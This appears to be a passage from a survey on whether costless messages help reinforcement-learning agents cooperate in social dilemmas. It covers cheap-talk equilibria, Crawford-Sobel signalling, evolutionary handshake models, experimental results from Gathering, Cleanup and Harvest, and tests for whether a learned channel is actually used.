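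In Chicken, messages can help the agents decide who gives way. With the payoffs given earlier, there are equilibria in which one agent cooperates and gets 1 while the other defects and gets 4, and one in which both randomize equally and average 2 each. Suppose each agent sends 0 or 1 at random, and agent 1 alone cooperates if the symbols match, while agent 2 alone cooperates if they differ. Neither agent can change the odds through its choice of symbol, and each expects 2.5. Joint reward is then 5, up from 4 when they randomize independently. It is still below the 6 from mutual cooperation, because once both agents have seen the messages, they must still play an equilibrium of the original game, and mutual cooperation is not one. A mediator that privately tells each agent what to do could raise joint reward to 5.33, according to the kind of calculation Garrido-Merchán carries out for another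 version of Chicken.

### A sender that knows more and wants something else

The messages so far have been about intentions, but an agent can also use a message to report something only it has seen. For example, an agent that has looked at a distant field might want its partner to put more work into it than the partner would choose. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such a sender can credibly report.

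In the standard example, which Garrido-Merchán restates, the state $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees it and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number $y$. Their losses are

$$\text{receiver: } (y - \theta)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{sender: } (y - \theta - b)^2.$$

The receiver wants $y$ to equal the state $\theta$, while the sender wants it to be higher by the bias $b > 0$. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would report $\theta + b$, so exact reporting is not an equilibrium.

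A coarse report can be one. Suppose the sender only says which of $N$ intervals contains the state, with boundaries $0 = a_0 < a_1 < \dots < a_N = 1$. The receiver's best choice is the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary $a_i$ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so its preferred value $a_i + b$ must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

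$$a_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{a_{i-1} + a_i}{2} + \frac{a_i + a_{i+1}}{2}\right], \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval must therefore be $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length $\ell$, the lengths add up to

$$N\ell + 2bN(N-1) = 1,$$

and since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form, so this inequality limits how much any equilibrium can convey.

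When $b = 0.1$, two intervals satisfy the condition ($0.4 < 1$) but three do not ($1.2 > 1$). With two intervals, $2\ell + 0.4 = 1$, so the boundary is at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender at the boundary would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Senders below or above the boundary strictly prefer to tell the truth. The high interval is longer because the sender is tempted to exaggerate, so a claim that the state is high has to be vaguer.

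A two-interval equilibrium requires $4b < 1$. At $b = 1/4$ the lower interval has zero length, and for all $b \ge 1/4$ the only equilibrium is babbling.

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The sender is also worse off, because its average loss in all these equilibria is the receiver's loss plus $b^2$. At $b = 0.1$, it loses 0.041 with two intervals but would lose only 0.010 if it could commit to reporting the exact state. Both agents would prefer full honesty to the coarse report, but the sender would exaggerate whenever the receiver believed it. Separate reward maximization again leaves both agents worse off, and more symbols would not help.

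Garrido-Merchán concludes that no architecture can exceed the limit, and that measuring how much information a learned channel carries really measures how far the agents' rewards diverge. I would not yet accept this for agents still in training.

The limit applies to equilibria of a single encounter. Learners can remain out of equilibrium for a long time, and a sender that meets the same receiver again may report honestly to protect its credibility. A channel that carries little information is also weak evidence of conflicting rewards, because agents with identical rewards can end up babbling too.

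The interval pattern depends on the state having a highest and a lowest value. Some experiments with learned channels use a circular version of the game, in which the state has neither.

### Babbling is always an equilibrium

A receiver loses nothing by ignoring symbols that are unrelated to what the sender knows or intends, and a sender loses nothing by sending noise to a receiver that ignores it. Garrido-Merchán points out that every equilibrium of the game without a channel therefore remains an equilibrium when the designer adds one. He also notes that a training run that ends with an unused channel may have converged correctly to an equilibrium.

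Whether learners get stuck there is a separate question. In his simplest example, the world is in state A or B with equal probability, only the sender sees which, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state. Guessing earns 0.5 and a working two-symbol code earns 1. Let $x$ be how much more often the sender uses the first symbol in A than in B, and $y$ how much more often the receiver chooses action A after the first symbol than after the second. The expected reward of each agent is then

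$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}xy.$$

The sender's slope is proportional to $y$ and the receiver's to $x$. At exact babbling, both slopes are zero, so neither agent learns. But almost any small accidental pattern grows, so gradient learners should leave babbling here, though slowly at first. They may settle on either of two equally good codes that differ only by swapping the symbols, so agents from separate training runs may fail to understand each other.

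With a small change to the example, learning can get stuck in babbling. Let the state be A nine times out of ten. If the sender starts out using both symbols about equally in both states, the receiver earns more by choosing A after either symbol, and it soon learns to always choose A. The sender's reward then doesn't depend on which symbol it sends, so it has no gradient to learn from. The receiver would choose B after a symbol only if the sender were more than nine times as likely to send it in B as in A. Both earn 0.9 on average, although their interests coincide completely and a code exists that would earn them 1.

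Even when agents have identical rewards and a good communicating equilibrium exists, they may not find it. Whether they do depends on where training starts, how they explore and how much reward the receiver can get while ignoring messages.

### Talk in repeated games

In the repeated donation game, no equilibrium involves any help when $\gamma$ is below 1/3, with or without messages. If $\gamma$ is at least 1/3, messages can help the agents settle on mutual help rather than mutual refusal.

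With $\gamma = 0.96$, the choice between the trigger strategy and never helping is the Stag Hunt described earlier. A player that never helps still gains when its partner plays the trigger strategy, so it also wants its partner to believe that it will reciprocate. A promise to reciprocate is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling. Aumann's objection applies, but it matters little here because a player needs only a probability above 1/48 that its partner will reciprocate. The trigger strategy can still be worth trying even if most liars would make the same promise.

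Gradient learners' early policies barely respond to the partner, so a promise made at the start of the game doesn't help them unless they also learn to respond to it. Messages during the game may be more useful, for instance when an agent sees only part of the map and others can tell it who has stopped cleaning the river. But these reports are also cheap talk, and an agent that has stopped cleaning has a reason to blame another.

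Talk can also weaken cooperation. After one refusal, two trigger players each face a future payoff of 0, but could get 50 each by agreeing to ignore the refusal. If both expect such an agreement, the threat of losing future help no longer deters them from refusing. Forgiveness then has to leave the offender worse off, for example by requiring it to help for a few rounds without getting help back.

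### The secret handshake

In evolutionary models, strategies spread through a population when successful ones get copied. Arthur Robson used such a model in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) to show how a costless signal can move a population out of a bad equilibrium. In his example, known as the secret handshake, a mutant sends a signal nobody else uses and cooperates only with others who send it.

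A small share $\varepsilon$ of mutants can spread in a population of hare hunters if they use a signal to recognize each other. They hunt the stag with each other and hares with everyone else, so they never risk hunting the stag alone. With payoffs of 4 for hunting the stag together, 3 for hunting hares and 0 for hunting the stag alone, the mutants earn $3 + \varepsilon$ on average, while the rest earn 3.

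In the one-shot donation game, the handshake works only for a time. Among agents that never help, the handshaking mutants earn $2\varepsilon$ and the rest earn 0. But once the signal is common, an agent that sends it and doesn't help gets 3 from each handshaker, while another handshaker gets only 2. These agents take over, and nobody helps. Robson found that a population can reach the better outcome in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma temporarily but not permanently. He thought his argument made cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated game, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

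Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, describe the whole cycle for a signal that slightly lowers the payoff of players who send or check it. Handshakers displace defectors, and players who give the handshake but then defect displace the handshakers. Silent defectors avoid the payoff loss from signaling, so they take over again and return the population to where it began.

They also sketch a case in which the cycle stops. Agents meet new partners each time but see at least two of the partner's past actions. If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, slightly costly signals leave cooperation as the only stable outcome. If it gains more against a cooperator, there is no stable outcome. In the donation game the two gains are equal, so it falls between these cases. The result also depends on agents seeing past actions, which keeps cooperation going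 after the handshake has started it.

The handshake needs a signal that nobody uses yet. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that it can fail if the incumbents already send every available message, or if they respond to mutants in a way that lowers the mutants' payoffs. The argument is therefore hard to carry over to learned channels, because agents with random initial policies usually send every symbol from the start, leaving none to serve as the secret signal.

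### Signalled intentions on a network

Three recent simulation studies test whether cooperation can survive liars in a one-shot donation game. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025), players first signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent, and then choose whether to help. Payoffs are scaled so that mutual help is worth 1, and the strength of the dilemma is $r = c/(b - c)$. Some strategies also incur a reasoning cost, written $\kappa$ here.

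The model includes four of the eight strategies that the two stages allow. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) add the other four in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*.

| Strategy | Signals? | Helps a signaller? | Helps a silent partner? | Pays $\kappa$? | In the 2025 model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Conditional cooperator | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
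| Lying defector | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Silent defector | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Suspicious cooperator | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Silent cooperator | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Conditional defector | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Paradoxical cooperator | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

When any player can meet any other, the four-strategy model behaves much like Robson's one-shot case. With $r = 0.2$ and no reasoning cost, lying defectors take over as players become more inclined to copy the strategy with the higher payoff. With a reasoning cost of 0.1, silent defectors take over instead. All four strategies survive if payoffs hardly affect whom players copy, but that is close to random drift and is weak evidence that the messages help.

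The result changes when players are placed on a 200 by 200 grid and each plays with and copies only its four neighbours. Conditional cooperators can form clusters and invade the silent defectors, whom they refuse to help. Unconditional cooperators then displace the conditional ones, because they behave the same way among cooperators but don't lose $\kappa$. Silent defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators and the cycle restarts, so cooperation survives because no strategy takes over permanently.

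Cooperation depends on the reasoning cost lying in a certain range. At $r = 0.2$ with no cost, lying defectors dominate even on the grid. Between about 0.16 and 0.26, the liars die out, and both kinds of cooperator persist alongside silent defectors. From about 0.27, silent defectors take over completely, so the grid alone can't sustain cooperation at this $r$, and the conditional use of signals must contribute something.

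The cost $\kappa$ supports cooperation largely by penalizing lies. A lying defector always signals and never helps, so it has no need to deliberate about its partner, yet it still incurs $\kappa$. An unconditional cooperator sends the same signal without that charge, so a nominally costless signal costs more when it is dishonest. If lying defectors are not charged, the cooperative result largely disappears in the four-strategy model, and conditional cooperators survive only in very weak dilemmas, up to an $r$ of about 0.02.

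With all eight strategies, cooperation on the grid stays high up to about $r = 0.3$, whereas with four it falls off after 0.15. Of the added strategies, the suspicious cooperator matters most. It helps others who are silent and exploits those who signal, so silence itself becomes a signal for mutual cooperation. In weak dilemmas it displaces unconditional cooperators and then loses to silent defectors, which adds a fourth step to the cycle. Lying defectors do worse than in the smaller model, though they still reduce cooperation sharply at $r = 0.2$ and a reasoning cost near 0.1. Defection still dominates in a population where anyone can meet anyone.

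Even this wider region covers only fairly mild dilemmas. At $r = 0.3$, the benefit of helping is about 4.3 times its cost. The donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ has $r = 0.5$, so it lies outside this region.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, let players sometimes adopt one of the eight strategies at random. They averaged over many values of $r$ and the reasoning cost, each between 0 and 0.3. On grids, small-world networks and random networks, cooperation peaked when players did this in about one update in a thousand. With much less exploration, a population that began as silent defectors stayed that way, and with much more, clusters of cooperators broke up before they could grow. Exploration barely raised cooperation when everyone could meet everyone, and it lowered cooperation on scale-free networks, in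 which a few players have very many neighbours. It also didn't help when the dilemma was strong or the reasoning cost was high.

This is only loosely like the random exploration of reinforcement learners, to which the study compares it. A learner that explores usually changes one action at a time, whereas these players switch to a complete rule for signalling and responding, so they skip the stage at which a learner has half a rule that earns it nothing. Unlike independent learners, they also copy successful neighbours. And the five agents sharing a river in Cleanup are closer to a population in which everyone meets everyone than to a large grid. These models therefore give little reason to expect that a channel alone will produce cooperation in games like Cleanup.

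### What experiments can test

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a learned communication channel should make no lasting difference to joint reward. Joint reward can rise temporarily while receivers still respond to messages, so experimenters have to train agents long enough for the gain to fade. If the gain lasts, it probably has a cause other than costless messages, such as memory of past encounters or a reward that includes the partner's.

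Messages could change outcomes far more in coordination games. Without them, gradient learners learned to hunt the stag from only one random start in eight, and a channel could in principle raise that to nearly all starts. If it brought no improvement, that would show that these learners don't find the better equilibrium, but it would not refute the theory, since babbling is also an equilibrium. Any gain should be more fragile with payoffs like Aumann's, which give a hare hunter a reason to lie, than in games without that incentive. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* found that the effect of talk among people also varies systematically with the game.

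When the sender has private information, its messages should become coarser as its interests diverge from the receiver's, and eventually carry no information. In the uniform example, this happens at a bias of 1/4. If messages stop carrying information well before that point, this suggests that the agents failed to learn to communicate. Messages that stay informative beyond it suggest that the agents have not reached equilibrium or that the sender has another reason to be honest.

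## Simulations without a message channel: how much joint reward is lost

To judge whether a channel helps, researchers need to know what the same agents earn without one. They can calculate this from the payoffs in the small games of the last two sections, but not in games played on a map, so there they train agents and add up the rewards. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used older learning algorithms. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer learners, larger populations and networks.

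### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents that learned independently. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agents mostly took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

In Gathering, the fruit-gathering game mentioned earlier, apples reappear after a fixed delay, and an agent that takes two hits from its rival's beam leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied the apple delay and the removal time, and measured how often agents fired after 40 million steps of training. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long. They did not learn to attack at all when apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect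 them.

These trained policies then supplied the payoff tables described in the background section, one for each combination of delays. Policies from the plentiful settings with short removal counted as cooperating, and policies from the scarce settings with long removal counted as defecting. Fear appears in these tables because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. One weakness is that the cooperating policies were trained where apples were plentiful, and a peaceful agent trained where apples were scarce might earn more in those settings than these policies did.

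In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is higher if both are there. Wolves hunted together more often when the radius or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. The payoff tables included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken.

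Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | rises | rises |
| Larger store of past experience | falls | falls |
| Larger neural network | rises | falls |

The results in the last row depend on which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to remove the rival it has to track and hit a moving target, which is easier with a larger network. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is the simple policy and hunting together requires coordination, so a larger network leads to more cooperation. This difference doesn't appear in a payoff table, since both games can produce the same Prisoner's Dilemma. More capable learners therefore won't reliably raise or lower joint reward.

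The result in the first row is surprising because, in the theory of repeated games, cooperation requires agents to care enough about the future. In Gathering, attacking takes time now but brings more apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to attack.

Leibo and colleagues reported beam use and joint captures, but not the total reward that each group lost. Their experiments show when these learners act against each other, but estimates of the loss must come from other sources.

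### A shared stock

Perolat and colleagues followed the joint reward of deep Q-learners throughout training in their commons game. Besides efficiency (their name for joint reward per step) and equality, they measured two other things. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\right],$$

where $t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ receives a reward. A group that harvests steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and one that strips the map early scores much less. Peace is the average number of agents in play at any step, which falls when agents remove each other with the beam.

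Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, agents moved more or less at random, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its highest level. Then the agents became good at finding apples. Each harvested as fast as it could, and the stock was gone about halfway through each episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had in the first phase.

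The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, they could remove a rival with the beam and take its share. Over time, they increasingly did this when apples were less scarce too. With fewer agents, the apples had time to regrow. Efficiency rose to slightly above its starting level while peace kept falling. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the outcome as exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint, which seems right.

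The measured loss therefore depends heavily on when training stops. At episode 1,500, the loss is more than half of the reward from random play. By the end of training, the group earns barely more than it would from random play, so there is no loss by this measure. A single agent on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably, so the group's result wasn't simply due to an inability to learn to conserve apples.

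In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did. When all agents had the beam, inequality was higher on maps with regions that an agent could defend. Exclusion thus protects the stock of apples partly by turning it into private property.

### Envy and guilt as rewards

Hughes and colleagues instead used actor-critic agents, which adjust their policies directly towards actions that turn out better than they predicted. In their Schelling diagrams for Cleanup and Harvest, even exploited cooperators earn more than they would if everyone defected, as Jaques and colleagues point out. Plain actor-critic agents still failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

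Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward. They took a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes, and adapted it to games in which agents receive rewards at different times. Each agent $j$ gets a running total of recent rewards,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that helps set how quickly old rewards fade. Agent $i$ learns from

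$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\, 0).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for being behind the others, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With five agents, an agent whose running total is 4 below one rival's and equal to the rest loses 5 at that step from the $\alpha$ term. An agent that is 4 ahead of all the others loses only 0.2 from the $\beta$ term. The penalty recurs at every step until the gap closes, so $\beta$ isn't comparable to the weights on others' rewards in the theory section.

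The guilt and envy terms worked in different games. In Cleanup, guilt helped and envy did not. Groups of five guilty agents found solutions in which two did most of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can get rid of its guilt by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine agents ahead of it, but fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined others as soon as they took too much. The group then conserved its apples but lost a lot of reward to the fines.

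Jaques and colleagues list a final joint reward of 89 for plain actor-critic agents in Cleanup and 275 for inequity-averse agents. In Harvest, the figures are 485 and 750. Selfish learning lost about two thirds of the joint reward in Cleanup and about a third in Harvest, relative to the inequity-averse agents. The true losses may be larger, since nobody has shown that 275 and 750 are the most a group could earn.

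Some of the lost joint reward seems to come from the difficulty of connecting an action to its distant consequences, rather than from selfishness. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that the signal helps by immediately penalizing an agent for harm that would otherwise show up much later.

Guilt also needs company. In a simplified calculation for a large group, Hughes and colleagues let a defector earn $d$ in the short run and a cooperator $c < d$. If a share $x$ of the group cooperates, the defector is ahead of the average by $(d - c)x$. With a guilt weight of $g$, its payoff falls to

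$$d - g(d - c)x,$$

which is below $c$ only if $x > 1/g$. With few cooperators, a defector is hardly ahead of anyone and feels little guilt. This fits the finding that guilty agents did well only when they made up most of the group, and selfish agents could otherwise exploit them.

### Training on everyone's reward

A more direct remedy is to add the others' rewards to each agent's own. In the appendix to their paper on influence, Jaques and colleagues trained agent $k$ on

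$$r_k + \eta\sum_{i \ne k} r_i,$$

and searched over values of $\eta$ from 0 to 2, along with the settings of the learning algorithm. The best weight was 0.85 in both Cleanup and Harvest. That is about twice the thresholds that Willis and colleagues estimated for their seven-agent versions of the games. The two numbers answer different questions, since a threshold is the least that makes cooperation worthwhile, but they do show that the weight that works best in practice can depend a lot on the set-up.

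This search produced the inequality described in the background section, in which some agent ended up with nothing in every Cleanup solution that scored above 20. A score of 20 is low if it is on the same scale as the 89 that plain agents scored. The reward formula probably explains the inequality. At $\eta = 0.85$, an apple that another agent eats is worth 0.85 to the agent that cleans the river, so cleaning earns it more than eating one apple once its cleaning grows two apples for the others. It therefore loses little by never eating. The formula does not reward agents for taking turns, and a permanent division of labour is probably easier to learn.

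Jaques and colleagues excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, and they report that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. These runs scored well because fewer agents were harvesting, just as the beam helped in the commons game by forcing agents out.

Excluding these runs is reasonable if the aim is to study cooperation, because an agent that can't forage isn't showing restraint. But the published Harvest scores then describe only groups in which every agent learned to forage, not the average over all training runs. If one method produces such failures more often than another, excluding them lowers its average more. A reader would need the number of excluded runs for each method to tell how much this matters.

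### Newer learners

Much of the recent work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compares independent PPO learners with agents that also give weight to others' outcomes. It tests them in Cleanup, a version of Harvest, and Escape Room, where some agents have to accept a lower reward to pull a lever before others can leave. The agents that give weight to others' outcomes never see anyone else's reward. Each learns to predict its own reward and applies this prediction to what it sees the others do, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place.

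In all three games, the best of these agents beat plain PPO on both joint reward and Nash welfare, which is the product of the agents' returns and so drops towards zero if any agent gets almost nothing. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it sets the best of several variants against one baseline. The variants with the highest joint reward again often left one agent with almost nothing.

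Plain PPO fell short in the main experiments even though every agent saw the whole map. A channel that only reported what each agent saw would therefore have given the agents no new information about the state of the game.

Selfish learning can reduce joint reward even with two agents. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports ten training runs per method in two-agent Cleanup, and the selfish actor-critic agents earned the least. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) compares two kinds of behaviour in a two-agent Harvest. Agents that refrain from stunning each other and sometimes wait for apples to regrow get about 0.3 each per step, while agents that stun each other and strip the map get about 0.06, so mutual defection loses about 80 per cent of the joint reward. The comparison doesn't measure how much selfish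 learners end up earning.

Such comparisons can now be run much faster. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine dilemma games in which training is at least 50 times faster than on an older test suite, and it includes PPO with individual and with common reward. Its main PPO learning curves come from agents that share one neural network. Sharing speeds up training, but the agents learn from each other's experience and can hardly develop different roles, so they aren't independent learners in the sense used here.

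### Larger populations and networks

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026, *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*) placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks and had them play a Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. Helping gave the partner five times what the helper gave up, so the dilemma was mild. Each agent saw only its opponent's last action.

Most runs ended in complete mutual defection on random networks where any two agents had more than a 20 per cent chance of a link (about six neighbours per agent). Cooperation survived better on sparse networks with long paths between agents. When the average path was shorter than 2.5 links, mutual defection made up more than 80 per cent of interactions in all but one of the random networks. At that level, the population gets less than a fifth of the joint gain available from full cooperation. In networks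 grown by attaching new agents to well-connected ones, mutual defection stayed at or below 60 per cent when paths were longer than three links.

The number of neighbours and path length usually change together, so it is hard to tell which matters. One of the three network types helps separate them because it starts with four links per agent and rewires some at random, which shortens paths without changing the total number of links. Mutual defection still rose with rewiring, though less clearly, so path length, or something else that rewiring changes, seems to have an effect separate from the number of links.

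The largest of these simulations has 640 agents and loses joint reward for a different reason, crowding. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, put 448 cooperators, who produce a resource, and 192 defectors, who only consume it, on a ring of 64 patches. An agent can't change its type and learns only where to move. Each agent loses reward in proportion to the number of agents on its patch. An agent that joins $n$ others loses an amount proportional to $n + 1$ and reduces the others' combined reward by an amount proportional to $n$, so its own reward reflects only about half the harm.

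The table gives averages over ten training runs. Welfare is the joint reward, which equals the benefit from the resource minus the crowding cost and a fixed production cost of 448.

| Who learns | Resource benefit | Crowding cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Both, at the same rate | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |
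| Cooperators only | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both, defectors at a quarter of the usual rate | 3,014 | 967 | 1,599 |

Cooperators learned to move towards rich patches and crowded there. This brought the population almost no extra resource, because total production doesn't depend on where the cooperators stand. Welfare was between 10 and 27 per cent lower than with random movement so, as in the commons game, agents that got better at pursuing their own reward left the group worse off than agents that had learned nothing. When Zhang and Zhao penalised agents during training for the crowding they caused others, much of the welfare loss disappeared.

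When only defectors learned, welfare rose slightly. The patterns also depended on how long the agents trained, so these figures describe agents after a fixed amount of training rather than at equilibrium.

### Self-interest or the learning algorithm?

These experiments show that certain learners, trained on their own reward, do badly in certain games, but not that every self-interested learner must. Leibo and colleagues described independent learning as a form of bounded rationality, because each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The LOLA agents described earlier also received only their own reward, but they learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because they took their partner's learning into account.

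Changing whom agents meet can have a similar effect. In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let each of the 32 agents choose its partner from the whole population, based on past behaviour. A second neural network learned to make this choice from the agent's own payoffs. On a fully connected network of agents, where random pairing would be expected to produce almost pure defection, a substantial share of interactions now ended in mutual cooperation. Although no agent was rewarded for another's success, being known as a cooperator became profitable.

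Showing agents their opponent's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent when they could see only its last action. Agents with defecting strategies could then pick out those that always cooperated and avoid those that would retaliate. When agents could see the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation recovered to more than 50 per cent, and the results no longer differed clearly from those without identities. Experiments with channels could face the same problem, because information that helps agents find good partners can also help them find agents to exploit.

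The size of the loss is less certain than its existence. In most of the map games, researchers don't know the true optimum, so they compare selfish agents with the best alternative they have tried. The selfish agents are usually also the baseline for a new method, and researchers have little incentive to tune a baseline carefully. Jaques and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their baselines the same search over settings as their own method. Even so, the loss has appeared with several algorithms, in groups from two agents to hundreds, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of it. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that none of the language models it tested fully resolved two similar dilemmas, so the problem isn't confined to small networks trained from scratch.

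The groups in Cleanup and Escape Room most clearly lack a way to decide who does the unrewarded job. Mohamed and colleagues got agents to share the lever-pulling in Escape Room by having each agent track how well everyone had done across episodes and discount its own gains if it had been ahead. This worked without messages, but the designers had to build a concern for fairness into the agents. Agents with a message channel could in principle agree to take turns, if they learned to use the channel and had a reason to keep the agreement.

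## How to tell whether a learned channel is used, and what an unused one shows

Joint reward alone does not show whether agents have learned to communicate or whether communication could help them. Adding a message channel to a game also makes the agents' networks larger, which can raise joint reward by itself. If joint reward stays the same, the agents' interests may conflict too much for messages to help, but the agents may also have failed to learn to use the channel, which often happens even when they all receive the same reward.

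### What to compare the channel with

The basic test compares agents trained from the start with a channel to agents trained from the start without one. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, treat a higher reward with the channel as sufficient evidence that the agents use it. However, the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cautions that the extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn even if they did not communicate.

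To check for this, researchers can enlarge the networks of the agents that have no channel. Pina, De Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did so in two tasks with a shared team reward. In a combat game, adding a channel did not improve results significantly more than enlarging the networks did. In the other task, four agents hunted two prey, and the team lost reward whenever an agent tried to catch one alone. Larger networks didn't help in this task, and only agents with a channel earned a positive reward.

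Training with scrambled messages is a tighter control. Each agent still sends a symbol, but the program replaces it with a random one before anyone reads it. The networks keep the same size and inputs, but the messages carry no information about the sender. The program should draw a separate random symbol for each reader, since agents that see the same symbol could use it to decide whose turn it is. In the Chicken example, random symbols that both agents could see raised joint reward from 4 to 5.

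Training once with the channel and cutting the messages off afterwards takes less computation than training a second model without messages, but the result is harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues point out that a network can fail when an input changes to something unfamiliar, even if that input never carried useful information. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports that reward on one simulated robot fell from 2,527 to 982 when agents whose policies had been optimized with messages acted without them. The paper acknowledges that only a model trained without messages could show whether the task needs them.

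*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) shuffles messages between agents instead, so that each agent still gets messages in a familiar form. This also measures how much trained policies rely on messages, and the same agents might have done equally well if they had trained without any. Small effects are even harder to interpret. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) reports that success fell from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent when a constant replaced every message, and takes this as confirmation that the agents used the messages, but a drop of 0.8 points could easily be noise.

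### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent makes it behave differently than an empty message would. Communication needs both, and each comes in degrees. Neither requires the receiver to benefit, so manipulation can also meet both definitions.

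Speaker consistency measures signalling. Let $m$ be agent 1's message, $a_1$ its own next action, and $p$ the frequencies over many games. Then

$$SC = \sum_{a_1, m} p(a_1, m) \ln \frac{p(a_1, m)}{p(a_1)\,p(m)}.$$

Speaker consistency (SC) is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action, or how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the action. Suppose an agent sends 0 and 1 equally often, and cooperates after 80 per cent of its 0s and 20 per cent of its 1s. Then $SC = 0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 = 0.19$. It would be 0 if messages and actions were unrelated, and $\ln 2 = 0.69$ if the action could always be predicted from the message. An agent that always defects scores 0 whatever it sends, because its action is never uncertain. A score of 0 in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't rule out messages about something else, such as what the agent has seen.

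Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula with the other agent's action $a_2$ in place of $a_1$. If agent 2 cooperates after 80 per cent of agent 1's 0s and 20 per cent of its 1s, $IC$ is also 0.19. But this measure can go wrong in both directions:

- Suppose apples are nearby in half of all rounds, and both agents can see them. Agent 1 sends 0 when there are apples and 1 when there are none, while agent 2 picks apples when there are any and otherwise walks on. $IC$ is 0.69, even if agent 2 never reads the messages.
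- Suppose agent 1 chooses between two actions at random and truthfully announces its choice. In half the rounds agent 2 earns most by matching that action, and in the other half by doing the opposite. Every pair of message and action then occurs a quarter of the time and $IC$ is 0, although agent 2 relies on the message in every round. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example.

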